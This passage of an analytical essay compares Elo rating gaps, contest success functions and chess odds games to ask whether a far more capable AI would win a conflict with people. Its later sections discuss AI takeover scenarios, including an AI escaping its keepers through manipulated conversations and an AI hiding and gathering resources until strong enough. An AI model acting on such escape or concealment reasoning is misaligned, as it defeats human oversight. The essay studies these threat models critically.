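|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 70 | 75% | 98% |
| 75% | 191 | 97% | over 99.99% |

If we rated players by best-of-11 matches instead of single games, the 70-point gap would grow to 194 points without anyone improving. This makes rating gaps hard to compare between different games. A game of Go contains many local fights, so it resembles a match more than a single hand of poker does.

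### When gaps don't add up

If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing. The Elo formula multiplies them and predicts that A will beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that this works exactly when, for every three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds of A against B, B against C and C against A add up to zero.

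Real results can break this rule even when everyone agrees on the ranking. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a game in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose the narrow wins are 55% and the wide one is 95%, and that all pairs play equally often. The best-fitting Elo ratings give these predictions:

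| Pairing | True chance for the first player | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 55% | 39% |
| 1 against 3 | 55% | 71% |
| 2 against 3 | 95% | 79% |

Elo rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1, even though player 1 beats player 2 more often than not. Player 2 rates higher because it beats player 3 so reliably that it scores more points in total.

The choice of opponents also affects the gap. Adding an exact copy of player 3 to the pool increases player 2's lead over player 1 from 77 points to 145, although no result between those two has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that developers can inflate a program's rating this way. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged programs shifted considerably when the set of opponents changed, even with one program's rating fixed at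 1,000 as an anchor.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, which they call consistency. In their model,

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ))),

where u is strength and v is consistency. A very consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably, but also loses more reliably to stronger ones. If people were half as consistent as engines, two engines 400 points apart on an engine list would be only 200 points apart when rated by their games against people. Bertrand and colleagues analysed people's games and programs' games separately, so their results don't show whether such a difference exists.

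Elo is still useful despite these failures. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model behind the formula on eight sets of results, including online chess and Go, professional tennis and people's votes between chatbots. They rejected the model on all eight. Yet Elo or a close variant predicted the next result better than more flexible systems in every set except the one for Hearthstone, a card game. Flexible systems have more numbers to estimate, and most players don't play enough games to estimate them well. With hundreds of thousands of players, a statistical test can also detect errors too small to matter in practice.

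But predicting the next game is easier than measuring a 700-point lead. Rating systems usually pair players of similar strength, and small errors in the curve matter little in those games. Over a chain of comparisons spanning several hundred points, errors in the same direction add up.

### Cycles

A ranking can fail if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Balduzzi and colleagues found such a cycle among three Go programs in DeepMind's published results. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network, which evaluates positions, and the other using a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, a separate program.

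| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The value-network version lost most of its games against Zen, but a tester who had seen only the first two results would have concluded that it almost always won them. Balduzzi and colleagues got all three favourites right by adding two numbers per program to describe its style.

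Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are common at middling levels of play and become rare near the top and the bottom. They compare this to a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. They found this shape in nine games, using computer-generated strategies.

They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses hypothetical players who identify themselves through a code in their early moves, then let one side win according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any cycle we like, so this part of the argument is weak evidence about games between people who are trying to win.

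Evidence from human players fits the spinning top reasonably well. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion online games and found that cycling peaked between ratings of about 1,300 and 1,700, where most players are, and faded at higher ratings. Bertrand and colleagues examined 4.7 million games between strong players on Lichess and found a consistent ranking among pairs who had met more than 80 times. The ranking of StarCraft players was less consistent, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

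An AI can be far better than people at a game without being close to perfect play. KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents, but it lost to an adversary that lost to a human novice, who would in turn lose to KataGo.

### What this does to chains of engines

The estimates of Stockfish's lead over Carlsen depend on adding up rating gaps between engines. In the chain through Rybka, only the first link comes from games against people, and the other 580 to 640 points come from engine games. If each 100 points between engines were worth only 75 against people, a lead of 600 would shrink to about 450. Assuming Carlsen never won, he would then be expected to draw one game in seven instead of one in 16.

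Selection can inflate a chain of ratings even without cycles. Leela Zero is a Go program that volunteers trained, and its ratings came from matches between each new network and the previous best one. *SAI* (2019), a paper on another Go program, says researchers believe this method inflates ratings, particularly when a network must pass a test match before it replaces its predecessor.

Suppose a new network must score 55% in 400 games against its predecessor to pass. A network exactly as strong as its predecessor has about one chance in 40 of passing by luck. If it does, its rating in the chain will be at least 35 points above its predecessor's, even though it is no stronger. A project that tests many candidates and keeps only those that pass will accumulate these overestimates.

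The improvement can still be real. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that tests against other opponents confirmed Leela Zero was getting stronger. A long chain of games between neighbouring programs therefore shows that the newest program is stronger more reliably than it shows by how much. More games of the same kind won't fix this, but games between distant programs, and between programs and people, would help.

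### Skill against resources

Ratings assume that both sides start equal. Economists compare a more skilled side with a better-equipped one using a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's skill and resources into a probability of winning. They apply it to lawsuits, election campaigns and wars as well as sports.

The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In the notation of Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the odds of winning are

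p₁ / p₂ = (C₁ / C₂)^m,

where C₁ and C₂ are the resources that each side commits and m measures how much an advantage in resources matters. If one side has twice as much as the other, it wins 59% of the time when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1, and 80% when m is 2.

This is the Elo formula in another notation. Define a player's strength as 10^(rating/400). The expected score then becomes

strength₁ / (strength₁ + strength₂),

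which is Tullock's formula with strength in place of resources and m equal to 1. A rating is 400 times the logarithm of strength, so subtracting ratings is the same as dividing strengths.

Hirshleifer notes that one can give each side a coefficient for how effectively it uses its resources. If we take that coefficient from the rating gap at equal resources, we get

odds = (resource ratio)^m × 10^(gap/400).

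A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A tenfold disadvantage in resources cancels that lead if m is 1. If m is 2, a disadvantage of about 3.2 times is enough, because 3.2 squared is about ten. The next table gives the disadvantage that makes the contest even.

| Rating lead at equal resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
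| 400 | 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 750 | 5,600 times | 75 times | 8.7 times | 4.2 times |

The calculation assumes that an extra unit of resources helps a skilled player and an unskilled one in the same proportion. Piece odds in chess violate this assumption, since a knight is worth far more to a grandmaster than to a beginner.

### How large is m?

When the resource is computing power, we can measure m from how many rating points more of it adds. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* shows that if each tenfold increase in a resource adds c points, strength grows as that resource to the power c/400, so m is c/400. The table also converts the earlier figures for chess programs and Stockfish 8.

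| Game | Resource | m |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, small boards | training compute | about 1.3 |
| Connect Four | training compute | 0.55 |
| Pentago | training compute | 0.55 |
| Connect Four | size of the network | 0.88 |
| Simulated football | training data | about 0.5 |
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019 | computing power | 0.6 |
| Stockfish 8 at 4,300 positions a move | search during play | 2.8 |
| Stockfish 8 at 137,000 positions a move | search during play | 0.44 |
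| Stockfish 8 at 1.1 million positions a move | search during play | 0.29 |

The value of m differs between games and between resources within one game. For Stockfish, it also falls nearly tenfold as the search grows. In Connect Four, more resources stop helping once a program plays perfectly, so m drops to zero.

Jones suggested a simple explanation for the result in Hex, where a player with twice the compute wins roughly two-thirds of the games. In a game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player who draws 200 numbers beats one who draws 100 two times in three, because each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest. This matches Tullock's formula with m equal to 1. Jones thought that Hex might work similarly, with each player choosing the best from a pool of strategies, but that the match might also be a coincidence.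 The m values of about 0.5 in other games suggest that it isn't a general law.

Theory doesn't determine the value of m either. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives Tullock's formula from a few general assumptions about contests, and *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) reports four ways to derive it. These derivations make the shape of the formula plausible for many contests, but m still has to be estimated from data.

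Even the shape is open to dispute. Hirshleifer's alternative makes the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂))).

With k at 0.04, the difference formula gives a side with 100 units about an 88% chance of beating one with 50, but a side with 20 only a 60% chance of beating one with 10. The ratio formula with m at 1 gives 67% in both cases. If we add a rating lead to the difference formula, 400 points make up for a shortage of about 58 units, whether the opponent has 100 units or 10,000.

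Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit battles on uniform ground with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference formula fitted better where the weaker side can take refuge, information is poor and the winner gets tired. A side with no resources is certain to lose under the ratio formula but has a small chance of winning under the difference formula.

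### Numbers count twice in Lanchester's law

The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a trade-off between numbers and quality in battle during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers on two sides, and α and β the rates at which each soldier puts enemies out of action. If everyone can aim at any enemy, the losses are

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers therefore wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

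If 200 soldiers fight 100 of equal quality, the larger side wins with about 173 survivors, the square root of 200² − 100². A side outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to hold out. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) specifies "more than" four, because at exactly four times, both armies shrink towards nothing together.

A different law applies when soldiers can't concentrate their fire. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), an army's strength is proportional to its numbers in ancient combat with hand weapons and in modern indirect fire, but to the square of its numbers in direct fire. Soldiers ten times as effective can therefore hold off ten times their number with hand weapons or indirect fire, but only about 3.2 times their number with direct fire.

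These break-even points match those for a 400-point lead with m at 1 and 2, but tenfold effectiveness isn't the same as a 400-point lead. Lanchester's equations include no randomness, so even a slightly stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer points out that this corresponds to letting m grow without limit in Tullock's formula. To describe real battles, we would need one number for how many soldiers make up for a given difference in quality, and another for how reliably the stronger side wins.

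Lanchester's law has had mixed success with historical data. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compared it with a new model on daily troop numbers from two Second World War battles. For the German force at Kursk, the square law did worse than predicting the average number every day. For the American force at Iwo Jima, it did about as well as the new model in one of three scenarios. The researchers were promoting the new model, and they tested predictions of losses, not of who wins.

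In principle, we can measure both the skill gap and m by watching many contests with different amounts of resources. The resource ratio at which each side wins half the time gives the exchange rate between skill and resources, and the steepness of the win-rate curve around that point gives m. Hirshleifer cites the military historian T. N. Dupuy's analysis of Second World War battles, in which the curve's turning point was slightly off equal forces. Dupuy attributed the shift to the greater effectiveness of German units.

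Neither the rating lead nor the value of m carries over from chess. A program 750 points ahead at chess may have a much smaller lead, or none, in another kind of contest. Even if the lead were the same, Stockfish 8's values of m would give very different answers. An opponent would need five times the program's resources to match it if m were 2.8, but about 18,000 times if m were 0.44.

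## Would a large skill gap be decisive in open-ended conflict?

Some writers argue that people would lose a conflict with a far more capable AI system as surely as an amateur loses to a chess engine. Handicap games support this up to a point. Engines trained to exploit human mistakes can start a fast game without a knight or even a rook and still beat most grandmasters, but an international master with an extra queen and five minutes on the clock can expect to win more games than they lose. Outside chess, the result also depends on what help the weaker side can get and who decides when the conflict begins, which ratings don't measure.

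### The argument from chess

In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman intelligence to a ten-year-old playing Stockfish 15. According to titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post about chess handicaps, the AI safety communicator Robert Miles has used the example of an amateur facing a grandmaster, and concluded that going into the details of such a fight is pointless. The argument runs roughly as follows:

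1. A much stronger player wins, although nobody can say in advance by which moves.
2. The world rewards general skill as chess rewards skill at chess.
3. An AI system could be as far above people in general skill as an engine is above an amateur.
4. Such a system would therefore win a conflict with people, although nobody can say how.

We can predict the winner of a game without predicting the moves, as the Elo formula does using only the players' ratings. Someone who refuses to worry about AI until they hear exactly how it would win is asking for a prediction that nobody could make about Stockfish's next game. But the evidence comes mostly from games in which both sides start with equal forces, and in a conflict with an AI system, people would start with control of nearly all the world's resources.

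### Playing Stockfish with extra pieces

titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1,100, tested how much a difference in resources matters by playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces missing. The engine's rating is 3,549, so with equal material the formula gives the amateur one win in about 1.3 million games.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Result for the amateur |
|---|---|
| Queen | one loss in 10 games |
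| Two bishops | two wins and two losses |
| Rook | first draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Knight | lost every game |

titotal's method was to play safely and exchange pieces. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, the amateur starts a queen-odds game with 39 points against 30. Once the two sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18. The amateur's advantage has grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

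An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although the usual count puts them only one point apart. The rook starts shut in a corner, so early in the game the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces. Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the player receiving it is around international master level, 600 when that player is rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds.

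titotal concludes that Miles's reasoning proves too much. It would make Stockfish's victory without a queen seem just as obvious, and Stockfish lost. There is always some disadvantage in resources that skill can't overcome, so the argument from chess needs an estimate of how large that disadvantage is.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish is a poor opponent for this test because it chooses its moves as if the other side will find the best replies. One player in the LessWrong comments on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports that when Stockfish is losing an endgame, its king often runs away from the fighting, because that delays checkmate longest against perfect play. A clumsy opponent then wins easily because the king isn't there to help defend.

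Leela's developers dealt with this problem by having it play knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play, then training its network on those games, as Marcogio9 (2024) describes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. The new network won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side and 10 extra seconds a move. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost two blitz matches to Leela, 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

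These results greatly weaken titotal's finding about the queen. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player needs a FIDE rating between 2,300 and 2,400 to break even with Leela at queen odds, in games of five minutes plus three seconds a move. If Leela with all its pieces is about as strong as Stockfish 14, playing without the queen lowers its rating by about 1,200 points. Titotal's nine good results out of ten imply a drop of about 2,800 for Stockfish. Under the formula, a player with a rating of 1,100 would be expected to score less than one point in 1,000 games against Leela at queen odds and that speed.

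More computing power alone doesn't produce this kind of skill. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions of Leela played better at odds as they examined more positions, but past a certain point they began to play like ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds. The solution was to stop updating the predicted opponent moves after a set number of visits to a position, so that the simulated opponent could still make mistakes while Leela kept searching for its own best move. This added about 150 points against people online.

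Even so, Leela's success depends on its opponents being short of time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares blitz games with slow games in which people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed in both.

| Games at rook odds | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
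| Slow, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |

The extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the human side. By comparison, receiving rook odds instead of knight odds is worth only 200, since the same article puts the break-even rating in slow games at about 2,400 for a rook and 2,600 for a knight. If time helped titotal as much at queen odds, a player rated 1,100 would still score only about 2% against Leela.

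Skill can't make up for every handicap. In early 2026 Leela played without its queen against titled players who played without a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first to make a winning score over 30 blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20–14. Many weaker masters would have made a winning score if they had kept both knights.

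The odds games support the claim that a stronger side can win from a position that looks hopeless. But Stockfish and Leela differ so much in how much material they can give up and still win that we can't infer this from a lead measured on equal terms. An AI system that modeled how people make mistakes could overcome a larger disadvantage than one that was only better at planning against perfect opponents.

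titotal also had an advantage that the ratings don't show. The amateur noticed the handicap and changed strategy, while Stockfish kept playing as though the game were normal. The missing pieces therefore compensated for a gap in chess skill, but Stockfish had no lead in general ability at all. One reader of titotal's post gives an example with the more general side at a disadvantage. Strategy video games often give the computer extra resources at high difficulty levels, and human players can still beat it reliably.

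### Long plans in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that skill doesn't bring the same advantage in the world as it does in chess. They accept that AI will surpass people in fields such as engineering and hacking, but they expect better information processing to help less the further ahead a plan reaches, because the results depend on chance and on many other people's decisions. A sophisticated model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but it loses that advantage for a day several months away.

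For evidence from people, Barak and Edelman use cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If fast and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

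The same data offer some support for the opposite conclusion. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 above the average, those with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above, and those with 250 or more scored 0.85 above. Scores rise with company size, as we would expect if reasoning helped. But companies also choose leaders for their contacts, ambition and experience, so the averages can't show how much better a company would do under a far more capable leader. The data also include no one who is as far above ordinary executives as an engine is above an amateur.

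Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI systems can easily learn long-term strategy by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Unlike a chess program, it can't return to an earlier position and try something else. This is a reason to expect slower progress on plans that take years than on tasks with quick results, but it doesn't set a limit. A system may learn useful skills from shorter tasks, and the leading systems' time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours since the essay appeared.

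Their most important objection is that the chess argument imagines unaided people, while people in a real conflict would use AI systems of their own for jobs such as finding security flaws or checking plans. An amateur who can consult Stockfish is no longer 2,400 points weaker than Stockfish. Similarly, Barak and Edelman compare a company run by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and expect the first to have little advantage, if any.

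AI assistants could remove most of the skill gap, but only if they are nearly as capable as the hostile system, they stay on the human side, and people act on their advice fast enough. Barak and Edelman think that checking a plan is easier than inventing one, which would let people use plans they couldn't have made. However, they acknowledge that the only explanation for some chess moves may be an enormous tree of possible replies. If a plan could only be explained that way, people would have to take it on trust or give up its benefits.

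### What chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to show that some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, a forecast stays useful for

T × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error).

If errors double every two days and the initial error is a thousandth of the largest acceptable one, the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision adds only another 20 days. Quantum uncertainty prevents perfect measurement, so even unlimited computing power can't extend the forecast forever.

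AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI system confined to a computer defeats its keepers. In one story, the system says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends in the system's escape. Some human brain activity seems to be chaotic, so no system could reliably plan such a chain, however capable it was.

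Chaos is much weaker evidence against plans that don't need long forecasts. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader points out that a capable planner would look for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Leela does this at knight odds. It can't predict which mistake a grandmaster will make 30 moves later, but it keeps the position complicated until the grandmaster makes one. A side can also revise its plan as events unfold, so it needs accurate forecasts only as far as its next decision.

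Luck can still protect the weaker side in a single contest. One commenter on titotal's experiment argues that in an uncertain world, an intelligence advantage counts only on average over a long time and might not decide one particular struggle. This depends on how many separate decisions the struggle contains. A small edge in each of 100 battles makes the stronger side almost certain to win overall, as it does in a long match, but a war decided by one storm or one failed radio message could go either way. The stronger side would therefore have the greatest advantage in a long conflict where it could recover from bad luck.

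### Are people already close to the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt the comparison with chess. They argue that machines beat people so easily at chess because the game rewards high-speed calculation, which few real tasks require. In many other fields, they think, unavoidable error limits performance, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

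The Brier score shows what an unavoidable error is. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Only the second part depends on the forecaster's error. For an event with a probability of 70%, the first part is 0.21, which is the best even a perfect forecaster can expect. But the probability depends on what the forecaster knows. With better information, the event might turn out to be 95% likely, which would reduce the unavoidable part to 0.0475. So we can't conclude from the formula that people are close to the limit unless we also know that no useful information is missing.

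In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. It points out that forecasters have already passed several apparent limits. Someone writing in 1980 might have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, and someone writing in 2010 might have named individual superforecasters, whom teams later surpassed. The project concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

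Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, treats both predictions as falsified or soon to be falsified. The evidence so far is more mixed. AI forecasters are now roughly as good as the best people, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI has clearly out-persuaded expert debaters and canvassers, but mostly on policy opinions or small donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give up a small bonus to charity voluntarily, so persuading them to do so is weak evidence that AI could persuade them to do something dangerous.

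They also argue that the thing to track is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. If they are right, a lead in reasoning wouldn't decide a conflict until it became a lead in power, which people could try to prevent. However, their essay excludes military AI, so it isn't a direct answer to claims about war.

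### Choosing when and how to fight

A chess player has to accept the position on the board and move when it is their turn. Several readers discussing titotal's experiment object that a more capable system with few resources wouldn't start an open fight. It could cooperate, make allies or hide, and gather resources until it was strong enough. In titotal's scenario, all the world's armies face an AI system that still depends on human-run power stations. These readers think a system in that position would already have made a serious mistake.

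Waiting could reduce the skill lead an AI system needs, if its resources grow faster than people's. Suppose it begins with 1% as many resources as people have and doubles them every year, while people's resources grow by 3% a year. It catches up after about seven years. If people notice after three years, it has only about 7% of what they have. Those three years still reduce the rating lead it needs for an even chance from 800 points to about 450, in a contest that follows Tullock's formula with m = 1.

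People could learn of the plan earlier than the system expects, particularly if they used other AI systems to look for it. Gathering resources also leaves traces, such as payments and electricity use. An undetected system would have a large advantage, but staying hidden until it is ready is itself a contest with the people looking for it, so assuming that the system succeeds assumes much of what the argument from chess is supposed to prove.

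Another reader points out that speed could matter more outside chess. Chess players take turns, so an engine that needs only a second still has to wait for its opponent. In a conflict without turns, a faster side could act hundreds of times before the other responded. Even in chess, cutting the human player's time from 90 minutes to three was worth about 600 points to the engine at rook odds. A system that could run many copies of itself would also gain numbers, if it had enough computers. But thinking faster doesn't make a factory or a ship work faster, so the advantage of speed should be largest in conflicts over information and smallest where both sides have to wait for physical events.

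The weaker side can change the contest too. One reader thinks human institutions would be easy to topple and mentions Operation Bernhard, Germany's Second World War plan to damage Britain's economy with forged banknotes. Another replies that a government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's savings, then issued notes that were harder to forge. Governments can often change the rules like this after falling behind, which Titotal couldn't do.

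A skilled side may also lack information that it can't get by reasoning. For example, an AI system can't calculate a submarine's location without some observation to start from. Secrecy helps both sides, so it isn't clear in advance which one would gain more.

### Conquistadors and modern armies

Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has argued since 2020 that the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque are precedents for a takeover by AI. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Albuquerque seized several major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that their advantages in technology and strategy were real but not enormous.

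Disease and local allies account for much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, in which tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought beside the Spaniards. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war over the succession. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he captured ports rather than inland empires, and his ships gave him an advantage at sea.

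Allies are a less damaging objection than disease, which was luck. Cortés needed skill to find peoples who resented Aztec rule and persuade them to join him, and an AI system might likewise recruit people. Selection is also a problem, because people remember the successful expeditions. Of about 300 men who marched inland with Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida in 1528, only four reached Mexico.

These conquests are decent evidence that a side with few resources of its own can sometimes win. They are weaker evidence on whether the world rewards general skill, because the conquistadors weren't more intelligent than their opponents. Their advantages were weapons, horses and experience of other wars, and we can't separate the effects of these from those of good decisions.

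Modern battles allow a closer comparison, since the armies often have similar equipment. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces, including cover, dispersion and coordination between weapons, matters more than numbers or technology alone. He attributes the very low American losses in the 1991 Gulf War to advanced weapons combined with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared defensive positions. The same weapons would have been less effective against better-prepared defenders. Leela similarly depends on human errors at knight odds.

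An army that fights better can still lose a war if its weaker opponents can replace their losses and have time to learn. Germany lost the Second World War to a coalition with far greater resources, even though Dupuy rated German units as more effective than their opponents. But the difference in effectiveness between those armies was probably tiny compared with the gap in the argument from chess, so the example doesn't show what a much larger gap would do.

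### Simulated cyber attacks

Cyber attacks are the closest thing to open-ended conflict in which researchers can repeatedly measure an AI system's performance. Researchers build an imitation of an organization's computer network and give the system a starting point and a target, such as a protected file. The system has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next. Researchers record how far it gets, and can repeat the test with more computing power or a newer model.

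Many of these simulated networks have no active defenders to notice the attack, change the passwords or disconnect a machine. Success shows that a system can carry out a long attack without step-by-step instructions, but not that it would win against people who were trying to stop it, especially if they had AI tools and controlled the network's power supply. The results still support the claim that general skill is useful outside games.

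Researchers could repeat the same attack against defenders with different levels of skill, numbers of people and amounts of warning. This would show how many extra people or how much extra warning defenders need to offset an attacker's advantage in skill. The result would apply only to the kind of network tested, and might change with the next security update.
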